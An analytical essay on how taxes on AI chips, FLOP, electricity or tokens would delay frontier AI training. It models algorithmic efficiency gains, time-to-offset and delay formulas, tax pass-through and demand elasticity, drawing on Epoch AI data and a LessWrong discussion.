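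The researchers then repeated the comparison at several scales. The Transformer, the 2017 network design behind today's language models, had a larger advantage over its predecessor, the LSTM, at higher compute. According to Epoch AI's account of the experiments, the Transformer was 6.3 times as efficient at 10¹⁵ FLOP and 26 times as efficient at 3 × 10¹⁶. The scaling-law study would have counted this growing advantage as progress over time, because developers were using more compute every year.

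When extrapolated to 2023 levels of compute, the experiments account for a 3,360-fold gain. The change from LSTMs to early Transformers contributes a factor of 352, and a better balance between model size and training data contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, these two changes make up 88% of the total. Tadepalli quotes a total of 6,930 from the same research, and the difference suggests how sensitive the extrapolation is. The largest experiments used about 10¹⁸ FLOP, roughly 100,000 times less than the scale to which the totals apply.

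If small models gained so little from new designs, better data is a likely explanation for how quickly they have caught up. The experiments left out improvements in data and post-training, including distillation and machine-written training text. Epoch AI makes a similar argument about GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3, language models released almost six years apart. If efficiency had grown 10 times a year, DeepSeek-V3 would be about a million times as efficient as GPT-2, and its design doesn't look different enough to explain that. Epoch AI suspects that most of the gain came from data, but says that neither data nor scale clearly accounts for all of it.

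### Prices as a cross-check

The price of using AI provides a check that doesn't rely on estimates of training compute. In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2026) multiplied token prices from April 2024 to November 2025 by the number of tokens each model needed to complete a benchmark. Among the models that offered the best value, the cost of achieving a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year on graduate-level science questions and competition mathematics. The average was similar on a software engineering benchmark, but it was based on only 21 prices.

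Some of that fall came from cheaper hardware and more competition. To remove the effect of competition, the researchers looked only at open-weight models, which leave little room for large profit margins because any cloud company can offer them. They then divided by the improvement in hardware. The remaining fall was about threefold a year, close to the lower estimates for training. This is only rough support for those estimates, because a developer can make a model cheaper to run by spending more on its training.

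The price of a completed task has fallen more slowly than the price of a token. Earlier research found that token prices at a given level of performance fell by a factor of 10 to 1,000 a year, but reasoning models use many more tokens to answer one question. Erol and colleagues (2025), cited by Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, calculated the expected cost of a correct answer, which fell by a factor of 24.5 a year on one set of mathematics problems but only 3.2 on a harder set. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) cites a newer average from Emberson and Roodman, a factor of 13 a year for a fixed benchmark score.

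Despite these falls, the cost of running frontier models through the same tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year, because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer. About half of the progress on the science questions came with higher spending per run.

### The range to use for a tax

For a tax on frontier training, it is reasonable to assume that algorithms cut the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 3 to 6 a year, with 2 and 10 as outer limits. The shared gains in the Secret Sauce data, the open-weight prices and the 2024 study are all near the bottom of the central range. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes a guess by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, of about 4 times a year, which is also near the bottom. These sources overlap, since most of them draw on Epoch AI's data.

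The true figure may be higher, because most of the estimates largely leave out post-training. Epoch AI's best guess with post-training included is 10 times a year, with an 80% interval of 2 to 50, though its author says it might change from day to day. For catch-up, the median of 16 times a year is a better starting point than 60, because it depends less on a few extreme results and the record of the major developers suggests a rate nearer 6.

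In *The Closing Window*, Barnett (2026) uses a range of 3- to 60-fold yearly reductions in the compute needed to discuss how governments could lose control of AI development. He worries that someone might train a dangerous model on a small, unmonitored group of chips, and the catch-up rate is the right one for that risk. Applying the 60-fold rate to frontier training would make almost any tax look useless.

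### Would costly compute slow the research?

All of these rates come from years when compute was getting cheaper and developers were buying more of it. A tax could raise or lower the rate.

A compute tax would make efficiency more valuable. If a training run costs $100 million before tax, a method that saves a tenth of the compute is worth $10 million without the tax, or $15 million under a 50% tax. Developers would have a reason to move researchers from other projects to work on efficiency.

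But those researchers need compute too, because they find better methods largely by trial and error. A commenter on the forum post *Algorithmic Improvement Is Probably Faster Than Scaling Now* argues that most algorithmic innovations would never have happened if a dollar had always bought the same amount of compute. Small experiments can't reliably replace large ones. According to Epoch AI, Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, has described many ideas that work at small scale but fail at large scale. Applied to a tax, however, the commenter's argument overstates the effect, because a tax raises the price of compute once and chips keep improving afterwards.

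How much a compute tax harms research depends on how easily researchers' work can replace experiments. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by one percent. Whitfill and Wu (2025), whose results Tadepalli reports, found that the elasticity depends on which compute is counted. For all research compute, it was 2.58, which means that researchers are a good substitute. For experiments at the scale of frontier models, it was −0.10, which is not statistically different from zero and means that a laboratory needs researchers and experiments in fixed proportions. A 50% tax would lead a laboratory to use about 65% less compute per researcher if the elasticity were 2.58, but wouldn't change the ratio if it were zero.

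This disagreement makes little difference to the total amount of research unless the tax is high. Suppose compute takes two thirds of a fixed research budget and buyers pay the whole tax. With fixed proportions, a 50% tax reduces the amount of research the budget buys by 25%. With an elasticity of 2.58, the reduction is 21%. If a tax tripled the price of compute, the reductions would be 57% and 40%.

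Growth in research input would soon make up for a loss of this size. The highest growth rate Tadepalli uses for research input, including experiments, is about 3.2 times a year. At that pace, it would take about three months to make up a 25% loss and about nine months to make up a 57% loss. A fixed tax would therefore delay algorithmic progress without lowering its long-run rate, unless it also slowed the growth of research budgets.

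If future algorithmic innovations improve with scale as the Transformer did in the small experiments, a developer that trains with a third less compute also loses about 16% of the efficiency gain from them. In that case, a tax on compute would slow algorithmic progress a little.

### Chinese developers under chip restrictions

China is the closest thing to a natural experiment on whether scarcity makes developers exceptionally efficient, because American export rules have limited its access to advanced chips since late 2022. In the regression of Mertens and colleagues, DeepSeek, the best-known Chinese developer, used compute only 2.3 times as efficiently as small developers did, compared with 61 times for Microsoft. The comparison is a little unfair to DeepSeek because it trains large models, whose developers tended to score lower on this measure (though not significantly so), and because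 the data end in March 2025.

Later evidence is more favorable to DeepSeek. In Scher's data, its V3.2-Exp model of September 2025 was the first to reach an index score of 65, with an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, although the data omit several American models whose compute only their developers know. DeepSeek had also nearly matched OpenAI's first reasoning model, o1, within months and with less compute. Epoch AI considers that unsurprising when software improves severalfold a year, especially if DeepSeek learned from other companies' models through distillation.

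The Chinese record shows that developers with restricted access to chips can follow the leaders closely. It is weak evidence that expensive compute speeds up research, because DeepSeek's followers and rivals abroad were also improving quickly. Much of the compute a follower saves also depends on a leader that had plenty of chips, so a tax that covered the leaders too would leave followers with less to copy.

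### AI that improves its own algorithms

AI systems already do part of the research that makes AI more efficient, and this could push the rate of efficiency gains well above any historical estimate. Better algorithms let the same chips run more automated researchers, which may then find better algorithms. Genewein and colleagues at Google DeepMind note that such a loop could make the growth rate itself rise, although physical and practical limits normally stop that kind of growth early.

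Tadepalli, of the research organisation GovAI, asks whether the loop could sustain itself with no additional chips or human researchers. In his model, AI has to take over more research tasks fast enough, and each unit of compute has to do more work, also fast enough, on the tasks AI already performs. His central estimate is that every doubling of cumulative research makes AI about 2.1 times as efficient. This is barely above the minimum of 2 that the loop needs, and the 95% interval extends far to both sides. Both conditions held in 49% of his simulations, though he warns against reading this as a probability. Efficiency was the weaker condition in 80% of the simulations.

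An Epoch AI analysis is more doubtful. If much of past progress came from running a few good ideas at greater scale, automated researchers with a fixed stock of chips would struggle to keep up the pace. The analysis still gives about a 15% chance of a 100,000-fold gain within a year once AI does all AI research.

A compute tax would raise the cost of automated researchers, which run on the taxed chips, but would not change the wages of human researchers. In Tadepalli's model, the amount of compute affects only how soon the acceleration comes. Whether it comes at all depends on how well research turns into efficiency and new abilities, so a tax would delay the acceleration without preventing it. The model leaves out the compute used in experiments. If frontier experiments require compute in fixed proportion to researchers, a tax could hold back automated research much more, because a laboratory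 could have thousands of AI researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

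## How long a fixed percentage tax keeps its effect

The guess that a worldwide 100% surtax on AI chips would cause a delay of only months comes from the comments under *Updating my AI timelines*, a post by Matthew Barnett on the AI risk forum LessWrong (mirrored at GreaterWrong, 5 December 2022). The post explained why Barnett had come to expect transformative AI sooner than before, with a median date of 2047. By transformative AI he meant, roughly, AI that makes the world economy grow by more than 30% in a year. He also expected regulation to cause a delay of 3 to 10 years, instead of the 20 he had once imagined.

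One commenter thought taxing GPUs would have a straightforward effect on timelines, and another asked what level of tax would delay them by even one year. The most specific answer was a guess of only months, based on the assumption that effective compute was doubling more than once a year.

One reply said that a few months would still be quite helpful, and that a government explicitly aiming for delay could probably design something that lasted longer. Another commenter first hoped that a tax and slower algorithmic progress would multiply each other's effects, then decided that a tax only moves the growth curve to the right without making it less steep. Two short formulas are enough to check these claims.

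### The time to offset

Let t be the tax rate, h the factor by which chip performance per dollar grows each year, and a the factor by which algorithms cut the compute needed each year. If a unit of effective compute costs P just before the tax begins, it costs P × (1 + t) just afterwards. After T years of progress, the taxed price is:

P × (1 + t) / (h × a)^T

This is back at P when (h × a)^T equals 1 + t. Taking logarithms of both sides gives:

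time to offset = ln(1 + t) / ln(h × a)

Chips improve by a factor of 1.49 a year in the central estimate, and algorithms by a factor of 3 in the lower of the two central estimates. Together they cut the cost of effective compute by a factor of 4.47 each year. For a 100% tax, the formula gives a time to offset of 0.693 ÷ 1.497 = 0.46 years, or about five and a half months. The table shows the time to offset in months for several tax rates and speeds of algorithmic progress, with chips improving by 49% a year throughout.

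| Tax rate | Chips only (a = 1) | a = 3 | a = 6 | a = 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 6.7 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 0.6 |
| 50% | 12.2 | 3.2 | 2.2 | 1.1 |
| 100% | 20.9 | 5.6 | 3.8 | 1.9 |
| 300% | 41.7 | 11.1 | 7.6 | 3.7 |
| 900% | 69.3 | 18.5 | 12.6 | 6.1 |

Raising the tax rate brings quickly diminishing returns. When a is 3, a 100% tax doubles the price and keeps its effect for 5.6 months. Adding another 5.6 months requires a 300% tax, which doubles the taxed price again, and adding 5.6 months more requires a 700% tax.

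The first column shows the price of raw compute. After a 100% tax, the price of a FLOP would take 21 months to return to its old level, but the cost of training a model of a given ability would do so within six months. A government that watched only the price of a FLOP would therefore overestimate how long the tax kept its effect.

Uncertainty about chips makes little difference. Progress would offset a 100% tax in 6.1 months if chips improved by 30% a year and in 5.2 months if they improved by 65%. Uncertainty about algorithms matters more. For frontier training, the offset would take 7.6 months at the lower limit of twofold algorithmic improvement a year and 3.1 months at the upper limit of tenfold. The 60-fold column applies only to small developers catching up to a modest level of capability, for whom a 100% tax would keep the price above its pre-tax level for about two months.

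### The delay

The delay is a better measure of how much a tax slows AI than the time to offset, because it accounts for how much an untaxed developer would also have benefited from better chips and algorithms over the same period.

When a tax multiplies the price by 1 + t, developers buy less by a factor of (1 + t)^e, where e is the price elasticity. With an elasticity of 1, the developer spends the same total amount as it would have spent without the tax, so a doubled price halves the compute it gets. If effective compute at the frontier grows by a factor of G each year, the developer needs D years to recover what it lost, where G^D equals (1 + t)^e. This gives:

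delay = e × ln(1 + t) / ln G

Epoch AI estimates that frontier training compute grows fivefold a year. If algorithms also improve threefold a year, effective compute grows fifteenfold a year. With an elasticity of 1, a 100% tax causes a delay of ln 2 ÷ ln 15, or 0.26 years, which is about three months. The next table gives the delay in months on the same assumptions, and the tax rate that would cause a one-year delay.

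| Tax rate | a = 1 (G = 5) | a = 3 (G = 15) | a = 6 (G = 30) | a = 60 (G = 300) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 1.7 | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 3.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| 100% | 5.2 | 3.1 | 2.4 | 1.5 |
| 300% | 10.3 | 6.1 | 4.9 | 2.9 |
| 900% | 17.2 | 10.2 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| Rate for a one-year delay | 400% | 1,400% | 2,900% | 29,900% |

The last column only shows how far the result can move, since it uses a catch-up rate.

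On these numbers, the commenter who predicted a delay of months was right, and a one-year delay would require a tax of about 1,400%. Each additional year multiplies the required price by 15. The three-year delay at the bottom of Matthew Barnett's range for regulation would require a tax of about 337,000%, so he must have been thinking of something other than a chip tax.

The original argument depended only on effective compute doubling more than once a year. If it doubled exactly once, a 100% tax would cause a delay of exactly a year, and faster growth shortens the delay. Growth of 15 times a year is almost four doublings, so the delay is about three months. Another commenter asked whether the claim was about the largest training runs or all the compute in the world, and the delay differs between the two. According to Epoch AI, the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has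 grown about 2.5 times a year since 2024. If the world's effective compute grows at that rate, multiplied by 3 for better algorithms, a 100% tax delays it by about four months instead of three.

One commenter in the thread saw a more than 10% chance of "draconian controls" that would leave the largest developers with less than 1% of the effective compute they would otherwise have had. With fixed budgets, a cut of exactly 99% is equivalent to a 9,900% tax. If effective compute then kept growing 15-fold a year from that lower level, the delay would be about 20 months.

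### Why the delay doesn't disappear

The delay from a 100% tax lasts as long as the tax does, although the first table might suggest that the tax stops working after five and a half months.

Suppose a 100% tax begins in January 2027, when a frontier developer could otherwise afford a training run of 100 units of effective compute. With the tax, it can afford 50, and it can't afford 100 until early April, about three months late. In January 2028, an untaxed developer could afford 1,500 units and the taxed one 750, an amount the untaxed developer could have afforded about three months earlier. In January 2030, the figures are 337,500 and 168,750, and the taxed developer is still about three months behind.

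The reply about moving the curve to the right was therefore correct. The tax delays every level of effective compute by the same amount of time. A fixed tax rate is enough to maintain this delay but not to lengthen it.

If the government later repealed the tax, most of the delay would disappear quickly. A developer with the same budget could immediately afford twice as much compute, if the chips existed. Only the effects of slower research and investment during the taxed years would remain.

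### The rate that would hold the price constant

To keep the taxed price of effective compute from falling at all, a government would have to raise the rate continually. After n years, the rate needed to hold the price at its untaxed starting level is (h × a)^n − 1. With chips and algorithms together lowering costs 4.47 times a year, the rates are as follows:

| Years after the start | Chips only | a = 3 | a = 6 |
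|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 49% | about 350% | about 790% |
| 2 | 122% | about 1,900% | about 7,900% |
| 3 | 231% | about 8,800% | about 71,000% |

In the middle column, the tax has to make compute about 13% more expensive every month. To hold the price at twice its starting level, a government would need a tax rate of about 790% after one year, even if algorithms improve at the slower pace.

Such a tax would lower the growth rate of effective compute, which a fixed tax can't do. Effective compute would still grow because training budgets are growing, by a factor of 3.5 a year on Epoch AI's estimate. If developers kept increasing their total spending at that pace, effective compute would grow by a factor of 3.5 a year instead of 15, and the delay would lengthen by about six and a half months each year, reaching about 19 months after three years.

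Developers are unlikely to keep increasing their spending this way. A training budget of $1 billion would have grown to about $43 billion by the third year, and the government would take all but about $480 million of it. Long before then, investors would probably have stopped funding them or developers would have moved abroad. So 19 months is a low estimate if the tax covers everyone and a high one if developers can escape it.

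### Whether developers would find the money

The assumption of fixed budgets means only that the tax doesn't change what a developer spends in total. Training budgets still grow by a factor of 3.5 a year, doubling every six and a half months, so this growth alone would cover a doubled price within that time. The delay formula already includes budget growth as part of G. If budgets stopped growing and only chips and algorithms improved, the delay from a 100% tax would be 5.6 months, the same as the time to offset.

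A tax would therefore delay developers longer if their growth slowed for other reasons. Some slowing seems likely, because training compute has been growing 5 times a year while the computing power of new chips has grown only 2.5 times a year. The largest training runs can outgrow the supply of chips for a while by taking a larger share of it or running for longer, but not indefinitely. If growth in training compute also slowed to 2.5 times a year, a 100% tax would cause a delay of about four months, and a one-year delay would require a tax of 650% instead of 1,400%.

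The elasticity is harder to pin down. A developer that will do almost anything to stay ahead of its rivals would find extra money, so its elasticity would be below one. A developer whose investors expect a certain return might cancel a training run that has become too expensive, which would put its elasticity above one. Three values show the difference for a 100% tax, again with effective compute growing 15 times a year:

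| Elasticity | Compute bought at first | Total spending, including tax | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 29% less | 41% more | 1.5 months |
| 1 | 50% less | unchanged | 3.1 months |
| 1.8 | 71% less | 43% less | 5.6 months |

There seems to be no published measurement of this elasticity for AI training. The best indirect evidence is historical, and it is mixed. Epoch AI's article on whether algorithmic progress reduces spending cites the economist William Nordhaus, who found that the inflation-adjusted cost of computing fell more than a trillionfold between 1945 and 2006. Over roughly the same period, spending on computers rose from a negligible share of the American economy to about 1% in 2000. Total spending rose as the price fell, as one would expect with an elasticity above one.

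After the dot-com crash, the share declined even though computing kept getting cheaper. Epoch AI attributes this to a partly saturated market, since a second mobile phone adds little for someone who already has one. During the recent development of AI, compute spending has again risen, by more than a factor of 1,000, while better algorithms have reduced the cost of training.

Epoch AI gives two reasons why cheaper AI could increase spending. The performance effect makes large training runs more rewarding, and cheaper AI services can replace other inputs, above all human labour. Epoch AI describes this replacement using the elasticity of substitution between AI and everything else the economy buys. This is almost the same as the price elasticity for a good that takes up a small part of total spending, and computing hardware was only about 0.6% of American output when Epoch AI wrote the article.

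If cheaper compute increases total spending, a tax should reduce that spending and cause a longer delay than it would under fixed budgets. But the history doesn't show that lower prices caused spending to rise. Developers also spent more because ChatGPT had shown that people would use such products, investors expected large profits, and competitors were spending more.

Still, the growth rates set an upper limit on the elasticity. Effective compute gets 4.47 times cheaper each year and its use grows 15 times. If falling prices were the only reason developers bought more, the elasticity would be about 1.8. Other factors surely increased demand too, which would make the true figure lower.

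With an elasticity of 1.8, the delay equals the time to offset. This would be expected if developers responded only to price, because they would return to their old level of compute on the day the price returned to its old level. If their demand is also growing for other reasons, they get there sooner. The time to offset is therefore the longest delay that higher prices alone can cause, as long as demand would not otherwise be shrinking. For a 100% tax, that is less than six months.

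An elasticity of about one is a reasonable working assumption, though the true value is more likely to be below one than far above it, because frontier developers are competing for a lead and some have rapidly growing revenue. SemiAnalysis reports that Anthropic's annualized revenue rose from $9 billion to over $25 billion in about one quarter in early 2026. A company in that position can pay twice as much for a training run if it considers the run important enough.

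### Slower research would add to the delay

Both formulas understate the delay because they leave out the hardware researchers need for experiments, as one LessWrong commenter also noted.

Under the earlier assumptions that two thirds of the research budget goes to compute and that researchers' work can't replace experiments, a 100% tax reduces the research that a given budget buys by 40%. With research input growing by a factor of 3.2 a year, laboratories would need about five months to recover this loss. Algorithms would therefore end up about five months behind where they would have been, which makes them about 1.6 times less efficient at any given date.

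Adding slower research to the direct loss of compute lengthens the delay from 3.1 months to about 5.2. The extra two months would build up gradually as the effects of the missing research appeared. This extra delay would be shorter if researchers could work around a lack of compute. It could also be longer, because the calculation uses the fastest estimate of growth in research input, 3.2 times a year. Even with slower research included, a 100% tax is unlikely to cause a delay of a year.

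### When the seller pays the tax

We have assumed so far that the buyer pays the whole tax. That may be wrong during a chip shortage, when sellers can charge far more than a chip costs to make.

Suppose that factories can make at most a million AI chips this year, at a cost of $8,000 each. Buyers want exactly a million chips at a price of $30,000, so the seller charges that and earns $22,000 on each chip. The government then adds a 50% tax. If the seller kept charging $30,000, buyers would pay $45,000 per chip and want fewer of them, so some would go unsold.

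A seller that wants to sell all its chips has to cut its pre-tax price to $20,000. With the $10,000 tax added, buyers pay $30,000 as before and buy all one million chips. The seller's profit falls to $12,000 a chip, and the government collects $10 billion. AI developers have as much compute as they would have had without the tax, so the tax causes no delay.

In this example, the seller could absorb a tax of up to 275%. At that rate it would receive $8,000 a chip, just enough to cover its costs. Only a higher tax would lead it to make fewer chips that year.

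A seller that can choose how many chips to make might also absorb much of the tax. Suppose it has no close competitors, its most profitable price is $30,000, and sales fall by the same number for every dollar added to the price. After a 50% tax, it would make the most profit by letting the buyer's price rise only $2,000, to $32,000. Sales would then fall by 9%, compared with a third under full pass-through and fixed budgets. With a differently shaped demand curve, the seller might pass on the entire tax, so high margins alone don't show how much of it a seller would absorb.

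In a competitive market, pass-through depends on how strongly each side responds to price. If S is the elasticity of supply (the percentage by which sellers increase output when their price rises by 1%), the share that reaches the buyer is roughly:

pass-through = S / (S + e)

If supply is completely fixed, S and pass-through are both zero. If supply and demand both have an elasticity of one, a 100% tax raises the buyer's price by 41% and lowers the seller's by 29%. This halves the time to offset and the delay given in the tables, so the delay falls from about three months to about one and a half.

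Supply becomes more flexible over time. A company deciding whether to build a chip factory or a data centre looks at the profit it will earn after tax. If the profit per chip has fallen from $22,000 to $12,000, some projects are no longer worth building. Fewer chips reach the market than would have without the tax, and buyers bid up the price. In the long run, if investors can easily put their money elsewhere, the price has to rise until building new capacity is as profitable as other investments, so buyers bear most of the tax. Albrecht relies on this case when he argues that a tax on capital doesn't stay with its owners if the supply of capital is elastic.

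How quickly this happens depends on construction times and on how long the shortage lasts. Large data centres take about two years to build, so projects that are nearly finished would probably go ahead. Tunguz (2026), in *The Beginning of Scarcity in AI*, cites a Bank of America projection that demand will exceed supply through 2029. If that is right, sellers could absorb part of a worldwide tax for several years.

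The delay from a tax might therefore appear only after about two years. By then, progress in chips and algorithms would have cut the price of effective compute by a factor of 20, so even with a 100% tax passed on in full, the price would be a tenth of its starting level. Effective compute would never become more expensive than on the day the tax began, but developers would still be about three months behind where they would have been without the tax.

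All of this applies to a worldwide tax like the one the LessWrong commenter imagined. If only one country taxed chips, the seller would have little reason to cut its price there, because it could sell them elsewhere at full price. Pass-through in that country would be high, and developers there would have less compute. The chips would go to developers in other countries, so frontier AI would slow only if those developers were less able to use them. Another reply in the thread added that designers of competing AI chips, such as the Chinese company Bitmain, could sell to untaxed countries.

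### Why high rents in 2026 are not a test

Tunguz reports that the rent for Nvidia's Blackwell chips reached $4.08 an hour in April 2026, 48% more than 60 days earlier. That is about as much as a heavy tax of 50% would add if it were fully passed on to renters. Yet AI progress shows no obvious break in its trend. Epoch AI's index of model capabilities has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, and the institute describes the trend as linear.

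Rents rose because developers wanted more compute at every price, a surge in demand that SemiAnalysis attributes partly to newly raised capital. A tax raises the price without increasing demand in this way, so the higher rents are not evidence that developers hardly respond to price.

In the example of the million chips, if buyers become willing to pay $60,000 each, the price doubles and developers still get all of them, but if a tax that sellers can't absorb doubles the price, developers get fewer. The price increase is the same in both cases, so it doesn't show how much compute developers would have given up if demand had stayed the same.

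Higher rents go to chip owners, who then have both the means and a reason to buy more chips. Tax revenue goes to the government, and the tax gives owners less reason to expand. High rents therefore tend to increase the later supply of compute, while a tax reduces it.

Another problem is that higher rents reach the largest developers late. A model released in the autumn of 2026 may have trained on chips that its developer secured well before rents rose.

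Tunguz links the shortage to service outages at Anthropic and cancelled products at OpenAI. This suggests that scarce compute affected even the largest companies, but it is weak evidence about training. The companies may have cut back on services to protect their training runs, or they may have postponed training as well. A better test would be a sudden rise in chip prices unrelated to demand for AI, such as one caused by an accident at a major factory. The higher server prices that Nvidia's customers expect in 2027 are slightly closer to such a test because they partly reflect the cost of memory, but memory is expensive in large part because of demand for AI.

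## How the choice of what is taxed changes the erosion

The delays calculated so far are for a tax set as a percentage of the price. A tax set as a fixed sum can become lighter or heavier as chips improve, depending on whether the government charges it per chip, per operation or per unit of electricity.

### One levy on two chips

Epoch AI compares two Nvidia chips launched about nine years apart. After inflation, the GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much as the P100 did in 2016, and it does about 200 times as much work per second. For round numbers, suppose the P100 cost $10,000, the GB300 costs $55,000, and the government put a levy of $1,000, or 10%, on the P100. The same levy on the GB300 could take three very different forms:

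| Levy | Tax on the P100 | Tax on the GB300 | Rate on the GB300 | Fall in the taxed price of a unit of work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed sum per chip | $1,000 | $1,000 | 1.8% | 39-fold |
| Percentage of the price | $1,000 | $5,500 | 10% | 36-fold |
| Fixed sum per unit of performance | $1,000 | $200,000 | about 360% | 9-fold |

A levy per chip erodes faster than a percentage tax because the price of a leading chip rose by about 21% a year over this period. It also rewards manufacturers for packing more performance into each chip, which they were already doing. Its advantage is that officials only have to count chips. In *Notes on Potential Future AI Tax Policy*, a blog post from the time of GPT-4, Zvi Mowshowitz adds that a tax on GPUs at manufacture or sale would create a system for tracking them.

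A percentage tax requires a price, and the chips that Google and Amazon design for their own use don't have one. Taxing what the two companies pay their manufacturers would leave out the profit margin that is included in the taxed price of Nvidia chips, so it would encourage companies to design their own. Total spending is easier to find in company accounts. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, and its compute spending grows about fourfold a year. A 10% tax on that spending would have cost it almost $1 billion that quarter. The tax bill would also grow about fourfold a year, but the delay to training would stay the same.

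A levy on performance can be calculated from the chip's specification sheet alone. Relative to price, it is highest for the chips that offer the most performance per dollar. If the levy equalled 100% of an H100's price in late 2025, then on Epoch AI's figures the same rate per unit of performance would come to about 230% of the price of a GB300, 440% for Amazon's Trainium2 and 590% for Google's TPU v6e, but only 32% for the H20, a weaker Nvidia chip. The Amazon and Google percentages look especially high because Epoch AI values those chips at cost.

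Such a levy also weakens the incentive to make better chips. It would cut the TPU v6e's advantage over the H100 in performance per dollar from nearly sixfold to 1.7-fold. Buyers would gain less by switching to efficient chips, and designers would earn less by developing them, so the levy might slow hardware progress. A percentage tax would leave the TPU's advantage unchanged.

### A fixed tax per FLOP

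Let c be the price of a FLOP when the tax begins, s the tax per FLOP, and h the factor by which chip performance per dollar grows each year. After n years, the pre-tax price is c / h^n, but the tax is still s. Dividing the tax by the price gives:

rate after n years = (s / c) × h^n

If the tax equals the starting price, the rate begins at 100% and grows by 49% a year. The next table applies the delay formula to these rates, assuming that budgets are fixed and that effective compute would grow 15-fold a year without the tax. Its last column shows the rate if the law does not adjust the tax for inflation.

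| Years after the start | Rate, adjusted for inflation | Delay | Rate, not adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 3.1 months | 100% |
| 1 | 149% | 4.0 months | 145% |
| 3 | 331% | 6.5 months | 305% |
| 5 | 734% | 9.4 months | 641% |
| 10 | about 5,400% | 18 months | about 4,100% |

Inflation reduces the real value of a tax set as a fixed sum, but falling chip prices matter far more. Epoch AI's data imply that inflation was just under 3% a year in this period. Without an inflation adjustment, the tax still rises from 100% to about 640% of the chip price in five years, and the delay is only about two weeks shorter than with one.

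The delay keeps growing because the price of a FLOP can't fall below the tax. The taxed price is c / h^n + s, and better chips reduce only the first term. In this example, the price starts at twice c and can never fall to c, whereas with a 100% ad valorem tax it would reach c after 21 months.

After five years, the tax makes up 88% of what a developer pays. Another year of chip progress would lower the untaxed price by a third but the taxed price by only about 4%. From then on, effective compute grows by a factor of about 10 a year instead of 15, almost entirely through larger budgets and better algorithms. The delay lengthens by a little under two months each year.

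Better algorithms keep reducing the number of FLOP needed for a given ability, which also reduces the tax. Suppose a training run needs $100 million of compute and the tax adds another $100 million. If algorithms improve threefold a year, the same ability needs 1/243 as many FLOP after five years. With each FLOP also about seven times cheaper, the developer would then pay about $56,000 for the compute and $410,000 in tax. The tax would be over 700% of the compute cost, but the total would have fallen from $200 million to less than half a million.

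For the same reason, the time to offset hardly changes. Under a tax per FLOP, the taxed price of effective compute returns to its untaxed starting level after 6.5 months, compared with 5.6 months under a 100% ad valorem tax. A tax per FLOP holds back the frontier for longer each year but does little to keep an existing ability expensive.

The rate would also rise unevenly. If a government had introduced a tax equal to the average price of chip performance in early 2023, the rate would have reached about 250% by the end of 2025, with most of the increase coming after mid-2024.

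Counting the FLOP a developer performs is harder than measuring a chip's capacity. The total appears in the developer's own records. An outside auditor could multiply the hours each chip ran by its peak speed, but this gives only an upper limit, because chips rarely reach their peak. A tax on capacity at the time of purchase avoids this problem. The tax is the same whether a chip is idle or busy, which encourages firms to keep their chips busy. Because the tax is due at purchase, it also encourages them to buy as many chips as they can before it begins.

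The erosion also depends on how the tax defines an operation. If it weighted operations by the bit length of their numbers, as Epoch AI's measure of performance does, a developer that trained with 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers would pay half as much per FLOP.

### Electricity

The energy efficiency of leading AI chips has historically doubled every two years, or grown about 40% a year, according to Epoch AI's *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year* (2024). With a fixed tax per kilowatt-hour, the tax on each FLOP therefore falls by about 29% a year. The price of a FLOP falls slightly faster, by about 33% a year. The tax rises by about 6% a year relative to that price, so it behaves almost like an ad valorem tax on compute. The two trends come from different sets of chips, so the small difference between them may not be real.

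The larger problem is that electricity is a small part of the cost of compute. Suppose an H100, with its share of the server and cooling, draws 1.4 kilowatts and electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour. Its electricity then costs about 11 cents an hour, or 5% of the $2.35 hourly price on a one-year contract in March 2026. A tax that doubled the price of electricity would raise the price of compute by about 5% and delay frontier training by a week. The tax would have to be about 21 times the price of the electricity to double the price of compute.

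Electricity is one of the easiest tax bases to measure because utilities already meter it. But Faivre and Cen point out that it is much harder to separate the electricity used for AI from that used for a data centre's other work. They give the example of a search engine, whose results indirectly produce data that companies use to train AI, and ask whether its electricity should count. A tax on all data-centre electricity avoids this question but also covers email and video streaming.

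Faivre and Cen expect companies to respond by using more efficient training methods, by designing models that give shorter answers, or by charging customers more. Companies might also move their computing abroad. A tax on reserved electrical capacity would instead encourage companies to keep demand steady, which helps the grid but has little to do with the pace of AI.

Revenue from an electricity tax could rise quickly even if the tax did not slow AI training. Epoch AI's *AI energy use* reports that, as of 2025, the power required to train frontier models was doubling every year despite more efficient chips.

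### Tokens and revenue

A fixed tax per token holds up against both cheaper chips and better algorithms, because they lower the price of a token but not the tax on it. Epoch AI found that the price per token at a given level of performance fell more than tenfold between April 2023 and March 2025. A fixed tax equal to 10% of the price at the start of that period would have exceeded the price by the end.

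Sellers already count tokens to bill their customers, but they also decide how to divide text into tokens. A company could lower a per-token tax by making each token longer. A company's internal use of its own model may not produce a bill, and running an open model on one's own computer doesn't produce one.

A fixed charge per use also favours powerful models. Brian Slesinsky proposed a small tax on every call to a language model, meaning each request a program sends to it, to discourage people from letting models run unattended in a loop. Mowshowitz objected that users would make fewer, longer calls and choose the most capable model available, so that each call was worth the tax. He thought the tax would push developers to train the most powerful model possible, and that any tax on use should be proportional to compute. His argument partly applies to a tax on tokens, since a fixed charge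 per token raises the price of a small model's tokens by a much larger percentage than a large model's.

A token tax also does not apply to training and can affect it only by reducing the income that pays for it. Faivre and Cen argue that governments should tax close to the source when the harm arises in production and is hard to reverse, giving the unrestricted release of powerful models as an example.

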